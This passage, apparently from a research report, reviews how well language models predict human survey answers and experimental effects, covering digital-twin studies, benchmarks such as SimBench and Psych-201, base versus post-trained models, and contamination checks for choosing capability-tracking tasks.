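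Overall, the labels moved all three models' ratings in the same direction as people's. Partial eta squared measures the size of this effect as roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the labels explain after setting aside the other factors. It was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.001 for Gemma 2, a small model from Google. For Llama 3.2, an even smaller model from Meta, it was 0.168, more than fifty times the human figure. People also favoured their own political side, rating headlines that leaned towards it 0.50 points higher than headlines that leaned the other way. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemma, and there was no gap for Llama.

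GPT-5.2's results show that a model without special training can produce effects close in size to those in humans. But this was one experiment on one topic, and the other two models were tiny by current standards. The measure of effect size also exaggerates some errors. Hoq and Weninger set the models to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the models' answers lack much of the random variation found in human ratings, and a modest shift accounts for a larger share of the total variation.

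Cohen's *d* has the same weakness because it divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. If the human *d* is 0.5, a model that predicts both averages perfectly, but whose simulated answers have only a tenth of the human standard deviation, will produce a *d* of 5.

Ye and colleagues designed part of Chiron's training to prevent this. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so the researchers constructed artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects. They trained Chiron on 63 experiments reconstructed this way, then tested it on 15 others and compared it with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the open model they had built Chiron from.

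| Measure | Chiron | Four comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's *d* (25 effects) | 0.224 | 0.798 to 3.895 |
| Correlation with human effects (25 effects) | 0.87 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Correct direction (42 effects) | 90.5% | 78.6% to 83.3% |
| Significant human results identified | 20 | 29 to 31 |
| Non-significant human results identified | 14 | 2 to 5 |

The reported improvement of 82% to 94% in effect size is relative to the three frontier models, whose errors of 1.254 to 3.895 are large enough to make them a weak baseline. A forecaster who predicted no effect in every experiment would have an average error equal to the average size of the human effects, and psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. Unless the effects in these studies were unusually big, that forecaster would have beaten all three frontier models. Comparing Chiron with its own base model,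 which had an error of 0.798, better isolates the effect of the special training. That training reduced the error by 72%, which is still a large gain.

Chiron's lead is much smaller on direction. It got 38 of 42 directions right, while the other models got between 33 and 35. The last two rows of the table show a trade-off. The comparison models predicted significant effects almost everywhere, so they identified most of the real ones but missed nearly all the null results. Chiron predicted significant effects less often. Across both rows, it made 34 correct calls out of 53, about as many as the others.

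More information about the participants also reduces the exaggeration, although less than special training does. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their participants and on the simulations. Claude Opus 5.5 overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 when it had only demographics, and by 4.9 when it also had interviews and survey answers. In one experiment, the human effect was close to zero (*d* = 0.04). The simulations based on demographics alone gave a statistically significant effect of 0.23, while the richer simulations correctly showed no significant effect. When the model had interviews, survey answers or both, its predicted effects correlated above 0.9 with the human ones, but five effects are too few to give this figure much weight.

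Famous experiments may overstate how well models predict human responses. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option applies if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. The researchers think the twins probably drew on published accounts of the classic result.

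### Individuals

A synthetic sample can have the right share of people choosing each answer while attributing the answers to the wrong people. Researchers can detect this error only by comparing each person's answers with those of that person's simulation. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) examines the problem using the World Values Survey and a 2024 survey of American voters.

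Park and colleagues collected unusually detailed data on 1,052 people. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, on topics from their childhood to their views on current affairs, and spoke 6,491 words on average. Participants then completed a personality test, several economic games with real money, and the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

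The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of this record and asked it to answer 150 GSS questions as each participant would. They withheld the participants' answers to those questions and removed any that substantially overlapped with the interview. With demographics alone, the model gave exactly the participant's answer 60.4% of the time. This rose to 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the participant's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

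Peng and colleagues used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions on their personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and demographics. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 did. The topics ranged from sharing news articles to the use of algorithms in hiring. GPT-4.1 was given all of each person's original answers and then responded to the new studies as that person.

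They measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin chose 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers for each outcome.

| Basis of the prediction | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation | Park and colleagues: exact matches |
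|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 | 35% |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 | 60.4% |
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | not measured | not measured | 79.5% |

(In the row for no personal data, the figures from Peng and colleagues come from GPT-4.1 without any description of the person. The figure from Park and colleagues is for predicting the sample's most common answer to each question.)

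The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They raised the correlation to 0.197, which is still low. The twins' answers were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave without any personal data than to those of the people they represented. The average difference, as a share of the scale, was 0.175 from GPT-4.1's answers and 0.252 from the real person's.

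Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 200 of their participants and found the opposite. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with its own generic answer 75% of the time and with the person 61%. When it had the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic answer 64% of the time and with the person 73%.

Both studies found that accuracy differs between groups. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the GSS simulations, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups when the model had only demographics, and by 5.2 points when it had the full record. The participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between political groups. Some apparent bias against a group may therefore reflect how stable its members' answers are.

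### How both results can hold

The accuracy figures of 0.748 and 72.8% are not directly comparable, because the first measure gives credit for near misses and the second requires an exact match. Random guessing scores 0.629 on the first and 35% on the second. At Columbia, GPT-4.1 without any personal data achieved 88% of the full twins' improvement over random guessing. Demographics added another 10%, and everything else the researchers knew about the person added the remaining 2%. In the GSS simulations, predicting the most common answer achieved 64% of the improvement, demographics added 3%, and the interview and survey answers added the remaining 33%. The two studies therefore differ on how much personal data improves predictions, even after allowing for their different baselines.

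The 2024 version of the interview study reported the well-known figure of 85% accuracy relative to participants' own consistency. The current result is 92% on the same basis (72.8/79.5). But always predicting the most common answer, which needs no model and no information about the person, would score 75% (59.3/79.5). A better summary is that the full simulations close about two-thirds of the gap between that rule and the participants' retest. The retest is not the highest possible score, as the square-root result from test theory implies.

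According to Peng and colleagues, the Columbia dataset's creators first reported that the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own answers on a retest. They did not compare the twins with simulations based on demographics alone. The later study used the same people and the same kind of twin, and its raw accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher. Its conclusion differed mainly because it included that comparison.

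Correlations can differ even more, depending on whether researchers calculate them across questions or across people. Suppose one person answers three questions with 1, 3 and 5, another answers them with 3, 5 and 7, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 for both. Across questions, the model's predictions correlate perfectly with each person's answers, because it correctly predicts how the answers differ between questions. But on any single question it predicts the same answer for both people, so its predictions don't indicate which of them will answer higher.

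Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people, and they point out that Park and colleagues calculated them across questions in the interview study. This helps explain why Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 for personality traits when the model knew only demographics. Those predictions were off by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as predicting the sample average for everyone.

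A similar distinction explains how the Columbia twins' correlation could improve while their accuracy did not. Take two people with the same demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. A full twin might predict 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order.

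The choice of questions probably matters most. Many GSS questions are about religion, family, work and politics, which people discuss at length when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the test questions, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. By contrast, someone's answers to a personality test and reasoning puzzles contain few clues about whether they will share a particular news article.

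A conventional statistical model helps check how much of the answer the personal data can predict. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on some participants' answers to each new question and used it to predict the rest. Even with the full personal data and 650 people in the training set, its correlation was below 0.29. The digital twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the new question, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. GPT-4.1 was therefore using the data reasonably well, but the data was little help in predicting answers to these questions.

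Park and colleagues made the same check on the GSS. Their decision trees, trained on other participants' answers to each target question, reached 72.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% without that training. An open model they trained on the interviews, surveys and target questions reached 75.2%. In both studies, the language model extracted much of the information that a trained predictor could, but the trained predictors had much more information to use on the GSS than in the other study.

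Results from their own economic games support this explanation. Given the same people's interviews, the same model predicted how much money they would share or contribute no better than demographics did. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The participants' own retest had an error of 0.21, so better predictions were possible, but the interviews were as unhelpful here as rich personal data was at Columbia.

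On two other benchmarks, models also predicted better when the known answers were closer to the new question. On the *BehaviorBench* personality questionnaire, which has five options per question, the best model predicted 32.4% of answers correctly from demographics and 49.0% from the person's answers to all the other questions. Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 29 areas of behaviour. In the 25 areas its training covered, Chiron predicted 52.2% of new people's answers correctly, compared with 42.5% for the best comparison model. In the four new areas, Chiron led by only 39.1% to 37.0%.

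The interviews are probably not the explanation, since predictions based on them were no more accurate on the GSS than predictions based on the participants' other survey answers. The difference between the models is harder to rule out. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any of these. Asking the interviewed participants the Columbia questions and having both models predict their answers would show how much each factor contributes.

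### Choosing tasks for an anchor

A laboratory that wants an anchor needs a task whose score would shift noticeably if the model really changed. The Columbia questions about individuals are poorly suited to this. If a change in training left a model completely unable to use personal data, its accuracy on those questions would fall only from 0.748 to about 0.734, and the laboratory's staff might well overlook the drop. On the GSS, the same failure would be obvious because exact matches would fall from 72.8% to about 59%.

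Before committing to a task, the staff can check whether a capable model could improve on simpler methods. They need the scores of a constant guess, a prediction from demographics, and a conventional model trained on other people's answers. If the three scores are close, even a very capable model may have nothing more to find in the data, and the staff should choose different questions or collect different information about the respondents. They can't tell whether there is room for improvement from a high raw score or a high percentage of human reliability.

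Predicting a population's answers to new questions looks like the best starting point. Large samples measure the correct answers precisely, current models are well short of the noise ceiling, and the task requires no personal records. Asking the model for percentages is better than having it play one respondent at a time, because role-play results depend on how the model plays the role as well as on its predictions. It is also important to score predictions for subgroups, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the national figure.

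Experiments are more expensive, but they test whether the model can predict how a change in circumstances affects people. The collection should include plenty of experiments with no effect, or a model that always predicts an effect will look better than it is. The staff should score the size of the effect in the original units, such as points on the answer scale, so that an unrealistically narrow spread of answers does not inflate it. They should also report the error from always predicting no effect. In a test with 42 effects, such as Chiron's, getting the direction right for three or four more effects is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

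Individual predictions are still useful when a person's record is relevant to the question. Collecting such records is costly. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. But a laboratory could reuse the same records for many new questions, as long as it kept asking the same people. Scores would vary widely on questions about religion, work and political attitudes, but very little on one-off choices in economic games.

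Chiron's results show that comparing different models on any of these tasks can be misleading. Chiron has far less general ability than GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, yet it predicted effect sizes much better after training on the right kind of data. Even its base model, without that training, had a smaller error than the frontier models, because its simulated answers varied more. Ranking the models by this score would put the most capable ones last. The score is easier to interpret when a laboratory compares successive versions of one model, with the same prompts and without training any version for the test.

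## Do more capable models predict people better?

Human-response tasks can track the capability of strong models only if more capable models generally predict people better. If they do, a falling score signals a problem. But if training a model to be a better assistant makes its predictions worse, a low score may reflect the style of training, and a laboratory could mistake a stronger model for a weaker one.

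Two large benchmarks give seemingly conflicting results. On *SimBench*, large instruction-tuned models (those post-trained to follow requests) predict people better than base models do, but on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments, they predict people worse.

### SimBench: gains from size but not from reasoning

*SimBench*, which Hu and colleagues first posted in October 2025, has two parts. The first has 7,167 test cases across the 20 datasets, each about the general population of its dataset. The second has 6,343 test cases about demographic groups in five large surveys, mostly on questions where the groups differ most. A model's score is its average over both parts.

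Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest at 40.80. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 34.55, and ten models did worse than an even guess. The table compares base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model and parameters | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 2.56 | −21.36 |
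| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | not tested | 28.40 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. The tuned models follow this trend only roughly. Doubling Qwen2.5 from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 14 points, but going from 32 to 72 billion added 4. The base models gained much less from size, and the larger Llama base model scored below the smaller one. Tuning hurt the smallest models and helped the larger ones.

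Longer reasoning made no meaningful difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could use 4,000 tokens to reason first, while o4-mini's score rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher reasoning setting. Asking the model to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3.

Hu and colleagues compared *SimBench* scores with other benchmarks to see which abilities go with predicting people. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, and 0.48 with competition mathematics. But they had only eight models, three of them versions of Llama 3.1. With so few models, the 95% interval for the mathematics correlation runs from about −0.34 to 0.89, too wide to show that mathematical skill matters less than knowledge. Larger models also do better on most tests, so a high correlation between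 two tests is weak evidence that they require the same ability.

Scores also varied widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on American opinion surveys, 5.5 on choices between gambles and −19 on joke ratings. Models were generally worse at predicting demographic groups than whole populations. The largest drop, about 10 points, was for groups defined by how religious they are.

No *SimBench* scores for later models seem to have been published. Newer models have been tested on a related task, imitating a chatbot user, with mixed results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4, from 2025, an overall score of 59.2, below the 61.8 of the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 and 67 on one conversation test, where a small model trained to imitate users scored 93. But both beat that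 model on a set of difficult social role-plays. Writing like a user is a different skill from predicting what users will choose, so these results only suggest that general ability doesn't automatically bring human-like behaviour.

### Psych-201: better base models, a wider gap after post-training

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, and the model has to predict each response from everything before it. In one session, a participant decides whether strings of letters are English words and rejects "seaplane". The model scores well on that response if it gave the mistake a high probability.

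Binz and colleagues scored models by log loss on participants they had set aside for testing. They compared each base model with its post-trained version using Cohen's *d*, averaged over experiments, where a positive value means post-training made predictions worse. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are modest, since psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

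Base models in the Qwen family improved from one generation to the next, while the gap after instruction tuning grew:

| Generation | Average loss of fit from instruction tuning (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap between base and tuned models can widen even if newer tuned models predict people no worse than older ones did, because the base models have also improved. Differences in model size also complicate comparisons between generations. The best model overall was the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, and Qwen's developers have not released base models that large for the later generations.

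Binz and colleagues told the model facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, but this made almost no difference (the benefit ranged from *d* = −0.02 to 0.02). Two differences may explain why Park and colleagues got large gains from interviews. A Psych-201 transcript already contains the person's earlier choices in the same task, which are probably more useful for predicting the next choice than the person's age is. The interviews were also far more relevant to the questions that Park and colleagues asked than a person's nationality is to a word-recognition task.

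Post-training models to match people can also improve their predictions. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers trained further on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside that training set, its fit improved by an average of *d* = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. It is less clear how far this improvement generalises. On *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.54, well above its base model's 1.21 but below the 16.56 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. In the game studied in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), where players gather clues before making a final choice, Centaur models performed near chance and were no closer to human strategies than comparable Llama models.

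### More computing power helps base models on most tasks

Model generations differ in many ways besides capability, so a controlled comparison is useful. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 85 small base models that shared a design and a source of training text but differed in size and amount of computation. As computation increased a hundredfold, prediction error fell steadily on all three tasks: the World Values Survey, the experiments in Psych-101, and a study that has followed Americans since 1986. Computation explained between 85% and 97% of the variation in error.

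The paper then compared 35 publicly released base models of up to 70 billion parameters. General ability, measured by a combined score on standard benchmarks, explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' survey answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis. The relationship tended to be stronger for places whose large cities appear more often in a sample of web training text. Compared with a weaker model, a more capable one has probably read much more about Canadians but may have gained very little new information about people in Pakistan.

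Performance on some tasks improves too slowly for scale alone to solve them. The best model predicted 65% of the answers in the latest wave of the American study, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computation. They don't expect scale alone to help with at least a third of the psychology experiments. These estimates are extrapolated from small models, so the exact multiples aren't very reliable. They also estimate that about 83 times the computation would bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. That estimate can't be quite right, because some groups in the survey data have only 30 respondents, and sampling noise would leave some error even for a perfect model.

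### Why the benchmarks disagree about post-training

The answer depends partly on how researchers obtain the prediction. Binz and colleagues used token probabilities for every model, meaning the probability that a particular answer comes next in the model's text. Hu and colleagues used them only for base models and asked tuned models to state percentages. For a tuned model, the two methods can measure different things. The probability of the letter A reflects how likely the model is to answer A itself, while a stated "30%" is its estimate of how many people would choose A.

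Hu and colleagues tried both methods on a range of tuned models. Every model scored better with stated percentages than with token probabilities, which often gave scores far below zero. The matching base models mostly scored above zero. If Hu and colleagues had used token probabilities throughout, as Binz and colleagues did, *SimBench* would also have shown tuned models behind base models. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from how tuned models are questioned rather than from the models' knowledge.

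The method can't explain everything, though, because tuned models sometimes predict people better even when researchers use token probabilities for both. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money, the base model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons and the tuned model's in 22. But the tuned model did better by 57 comparisons to 14 in games played only once, and by 62 to 28 in choices between lotteries.

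The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead in the longer games. The base models still won about five to one when they and the tuned models received the same prompt, whether in plain text or in the tuned model's usual chat format. Asking explicitly what a human would do didn't help the tuned models.

Whether tuned or base models predict better seems to depend on the history of play. Tuned models won 61 to 32 in the first round of the bargaining game, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. A plausible reason is that a base model has learned to continue whatever text it is given, so a record of someone's earlier choices gives it a pattern to continue. A tuned model may rely more on what a sensible person would generally do. Psych-201 consists of long records of people's choices, whereas each *SimBench* question stands alone.

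| Study | What the model predicts | Method for tuned models | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A group's answers to one question | Stated percentages | Tuned, among larger models |
| Shapira and colleagues, one-off choices | The share of people choosing an option | Token probabilities | Tuned |
| Shapira and colleagues, repeated games | One person's next decision | Token probabilities | Base |
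| Binz and colleagues | One person's next response | Token probabilities | Base |

The effect of tuning also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues grouped *SimBench* questions by the entropy of the human answers, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when people are evenly divided, and measured how much tuning changed the scores of 13 models. Tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94. Above an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24, tuning lowered scores.

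This correlation is between averages over groups of questions, so the effect of tuning on any single question is much less predictable. Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points on average by making predictions less spread out, but raised them by 6.46 through other changes, probably including better instruction-following. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random values from a specified distribution, similarly finds that tuning usually reduces variety and adds little knowledge of the distribution.

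Some of the base models' advantage on divided questions may come from guessing close to evenly rather than from capturing why people disagree. An even guess is nearly right whenever people are almost evenly divided, and Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter base model scored only 1.21 overall, barely better than such a guess. An evaluator could check this explanation by testing whether the model predicts *which* questions divide people.

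### Do reasoning models expect people to be too rational?

Hu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning doesn't help because it leads models to deliberate more rationally than people do. Some evidence supports this. On Psych-201, reasoning problems were one of the two areas where post-training worsened predictions most. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* reports that extended reasoning moved eight models towards near-perfect memory of the clues they had seen, which people don't have.

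Other results fit the explanation poorly. Excessive rationality should do the most harm on choices between gambles, where there is a simple calculation to follow and people often depart from it. But reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the *SimBench* gambles from 5.5 to 15.8. That is one model on noisy data, but under this explanation the score should have fallen. The other area damaged most on Psych-201 was psycholinguistics, which includes judging whether words exist and how similar they are. It is hard to see how too much rationality would spoil those predictions. Training models to process images also reduced the fit, although that training is not meant to make them more rational.

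The results from one-off games are also more complicated than the theory suggests. Shapira and colleagues compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models, so tuning moved predictions towards game theory. But people's actual choices followed the equilibrium more closely than either, with a correlation of 0.62, and moving towards it made the tuned models more accurate.

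A simpler explanation, that post-training makes models overconfident, can't fully account for their worse predictions. Overconfidence would worsen their log loss but not their accuracy, because their top choices would stay the same. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell too, so post-training must also have changed which response the models ranked as most likely. The results from repeated games also suggest this, since making predictions more extreme would not by itself change their correlation with people's choices much.

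Excessive rationality is probably a problem on some tasks, but it doesn't explain the general loss of fit. Psych-201 also can't show what happens when a model reasons before it answers, because Binz and colleagues measured the probability of each response directly from the transcript, without letting the model reason first. Their result is about the lasting effects of reasoning training, while the *SimBench* comparison is mostly about using more reasoning when answering.

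### Inability or poor elicitation?

A model may predict people badly because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because the evaluator's prompt fails to elicit it. The simplest test is to ask in several ways. If a tuned model's token probabilities are poor predictions but its stated percentages are good ones, as on *SimBench*, the model has the knowledge. Failure under every prompt tried is less conclusive, since an untried prompt might work better.

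*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) shows that a small change in set-up can greatly change how models behave. In simulated negotiations over regulations between agents run by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or DeepSeek V3.2, none of the 180 runs without notes ended in agreement, whether or not the agents could reason first. When each agent kept a short private record of concessions and open issues, 84 of 90 runs ended in agreement. But Andric had no human results for the same negotiations and considers near-universal compromise implausible too, so the study doesn't show that notes made the models better at predicting people.

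Further training on human responses is a stronger test, because it shows the model what kind of prediction the evaluator wants. Ziems and colleagues applied it to five psychology experiments on which larger base models had little or no advantage. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes up to 8 billion parameters on data from Psych-101. After this training, larger models did significantly better than smaller ones in one of the five experiments, which suggests that they had been able to learn the behaviour but had not shown it before. In the other four, size still made no significant difference. The training seems to have been adequate, since larger models outperformed smaller ones on two comparison experiments.

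Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not enough for those four tasks, at least in the range they tested. But performance would also stay flat as models grew if every model had reached the noise ceiling. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator needs an estimate of the ceiling or a specialised model that predicts people better on the task. If larger language models still can't match that specialised model after training, that is good evidence that they lack the ability.

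A laboratory could run this test on its own models. It would give the base and post-trained versions of each generation the same further training on human responses, then score them with the same proper scoring rule on new questions with a known noise ceiling. If the post-trained version caught up after a little training, the earlier gap was probably due to elicitation. If it stayed behind and still scored below the ceiling, post-training had probably damaged something harder to recover. Outside evaluators usually can't make this comparison for the strongest commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

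## What do tests on responses not yet given show?

A model can predict a survey result because it understands the people surveyed, or because it read the result during training. Most of the studies described so far used responses that already existed, so memorization may explain part of their scores. Tests on responses that nobody has given yet rule out this explanation. In one such test, simulated voters predicted US Senate elections somewhat less accurately than real polls did. AI systems now match professional forecasters on general questions about the future, but it is unclear how many of those questions depend on what people say or choose.

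### How answers get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test answers, or reports of them, in a model's training data. It can affect any benchmark, but human-response tasks are especially vulnerable because their results are reported in many places, and deleting the original data file does not remove those reports. The solution to a programming exercise may appear in only a few places, which a developer can search for. A poll's main result, however, appears in the pollster's announcement, in news stories, and in later articles that compare it with newer polls. Textbooks, lecture notes and blogs also describe the famous experiments in psychology and economics, often with the exact figures.

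Evaluators also tend to choose the most widely reported material, because the best surveys and the most replicated experiments have the most reliable human data. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published in November 2026 by the American survey company Verasight, gives the example of a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. They had a language model predict how real survey participants voted between 2012 and 2020, and it was right about 90% of the time. But the model's training data could have included reports of how each kind of voter behaved in those elections, so the figure does not show how well the model would predict the next one.

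Anyone predicting this year's answer to a survey question should use last year's answer if they know it, so knowledge of earlier results is not always a flaw. But it is a mistake for an evaluator to treat a remembered answer as evidence that the model could predict an unknown one.

### Unpublished studies and later dates

One check is to use studies that the model could not have read, as the large test of GPT-4 on American survey experiments did.

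The check can still miss indirect contamination. An unpublished experiment often repeats an idea from a published one, and a model that remembers the published result will usually get the direction of the new one right. Conference talks and registered study plans can also reveal what the researchers expect to find. The check becomes unreliable once the results are published. Studies that were new to GPT-4 have since appeared in a journal article, so they are no longer a safe test for models trained after its publication.

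Another check is to use only events that happened after training. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions began three days after the latest stated training cutoff, 1 July 2024. The models received news summaries to bring them up to date, but these could also leak answers. For 334 questions, Lu collected the articles after the events and filtered them by publication date. A newspaper can update a story without changing that date, so an article that seems to predate the event may reveal its outcome. For the other 130 questions, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened. The models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that little leaked.

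Answers given at a later date can also be familiar to a model. Verasight tested simulated respondents against a June 2025 survey of 1,500 American adults. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts the error in this first test at about 4 percentage points for Donald Trump's approval rating, but describes the predictions for new and less polarised questions as bad. Pollsters measure approval ratings constantly, and the ratings usually change slowly, so a model that has learned an older rating can get close to the new one by repeating it. The evaluator should therefore compare the model's prediction with a forecast that repeats the last published figure.

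### Changing the rules of famous games

Another option is to alter a famous experiment so that the published result no longer applies. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a benchmark that does this with five economic and social games. Copies of the same model play against each other. Bin Tareaf tested 12 open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

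In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Accepting any offer above zero therefore earns the second player more points than rejecting it, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In SILICA's altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more points. A model that has only memorised the human pattern should still accept offers of 33 or 37.

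Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish these two explanations, and most of the models never made such offers when they played the first role. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. The results varied widely:

- R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason, rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.
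- Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points compared with rejecting.
- Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10 points when it could have had 40.

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised threshold. That may be right, but memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model showed no threshold in the original game, where the human pattern comes from. Its behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of memorisation. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or to take advantage of the other by defecting. People often defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B still defected in 32% of the final rounds, after cooperating in all of the first nine rounds.

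SILICA also includes a much easier check, which is to ask a model whether it recognises the experiment. The models' answers predicted none of their behaviour in the altered games.

Even a well-designed alteration can lead to the wrong conclusion. Bin Tareaf tested models in a game where 24 players, meeting in pairs, try to settle on one of ten names. Every player saw the names in the same order, and several models agreed from the first interactions, always on the first name in the list. This looked like a memorised outcome rather than negotiation. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each player, most models still reached agreement, usually on the same name as before, but they took about one and a half to two and a half times as long. They had a shared preference among the names, and the common order had hidden the negotiation.

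A low score doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. In the public goods game, four players repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. People typically start by giving about half of what they have and give less over time. Eight of 11 models matched the human starting level, but none matched the final level, and seven gave more at the end than at the beginning. Descriptions of this game usually mention that contributions fall, so the models had probably read about the decline but didn't reproduce it.

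SILICA's main limitation for evaluating predictions is that it has no human results for the altered games. People used to the ordinary ultimatum game might keep some of their old habits when rejecting offers becomes profitable, and then a model that follows the new payoffs perfectly would be a poor guide to their behaviour. In addition, the models played the games themselves rather than predicting how people would play. To turn an altered experiment into a human-response task, researchers have to recruit people to take part in it, and they can ask for the model's prediction before the experiment is run.

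### How to run a prospective test

In a prospective test, the evaluator fixes the predictions before the human responses exist. There are five steps:

1. Write the exact question, including the answer options, the group of people, the sample size and the dates. Add a resolution rule that determines the correct answer and covers foreseeable problems, such as a delayed survey.
2. Choose the score and the baselines. For a repeated survey question, one baseline should be the last published result.
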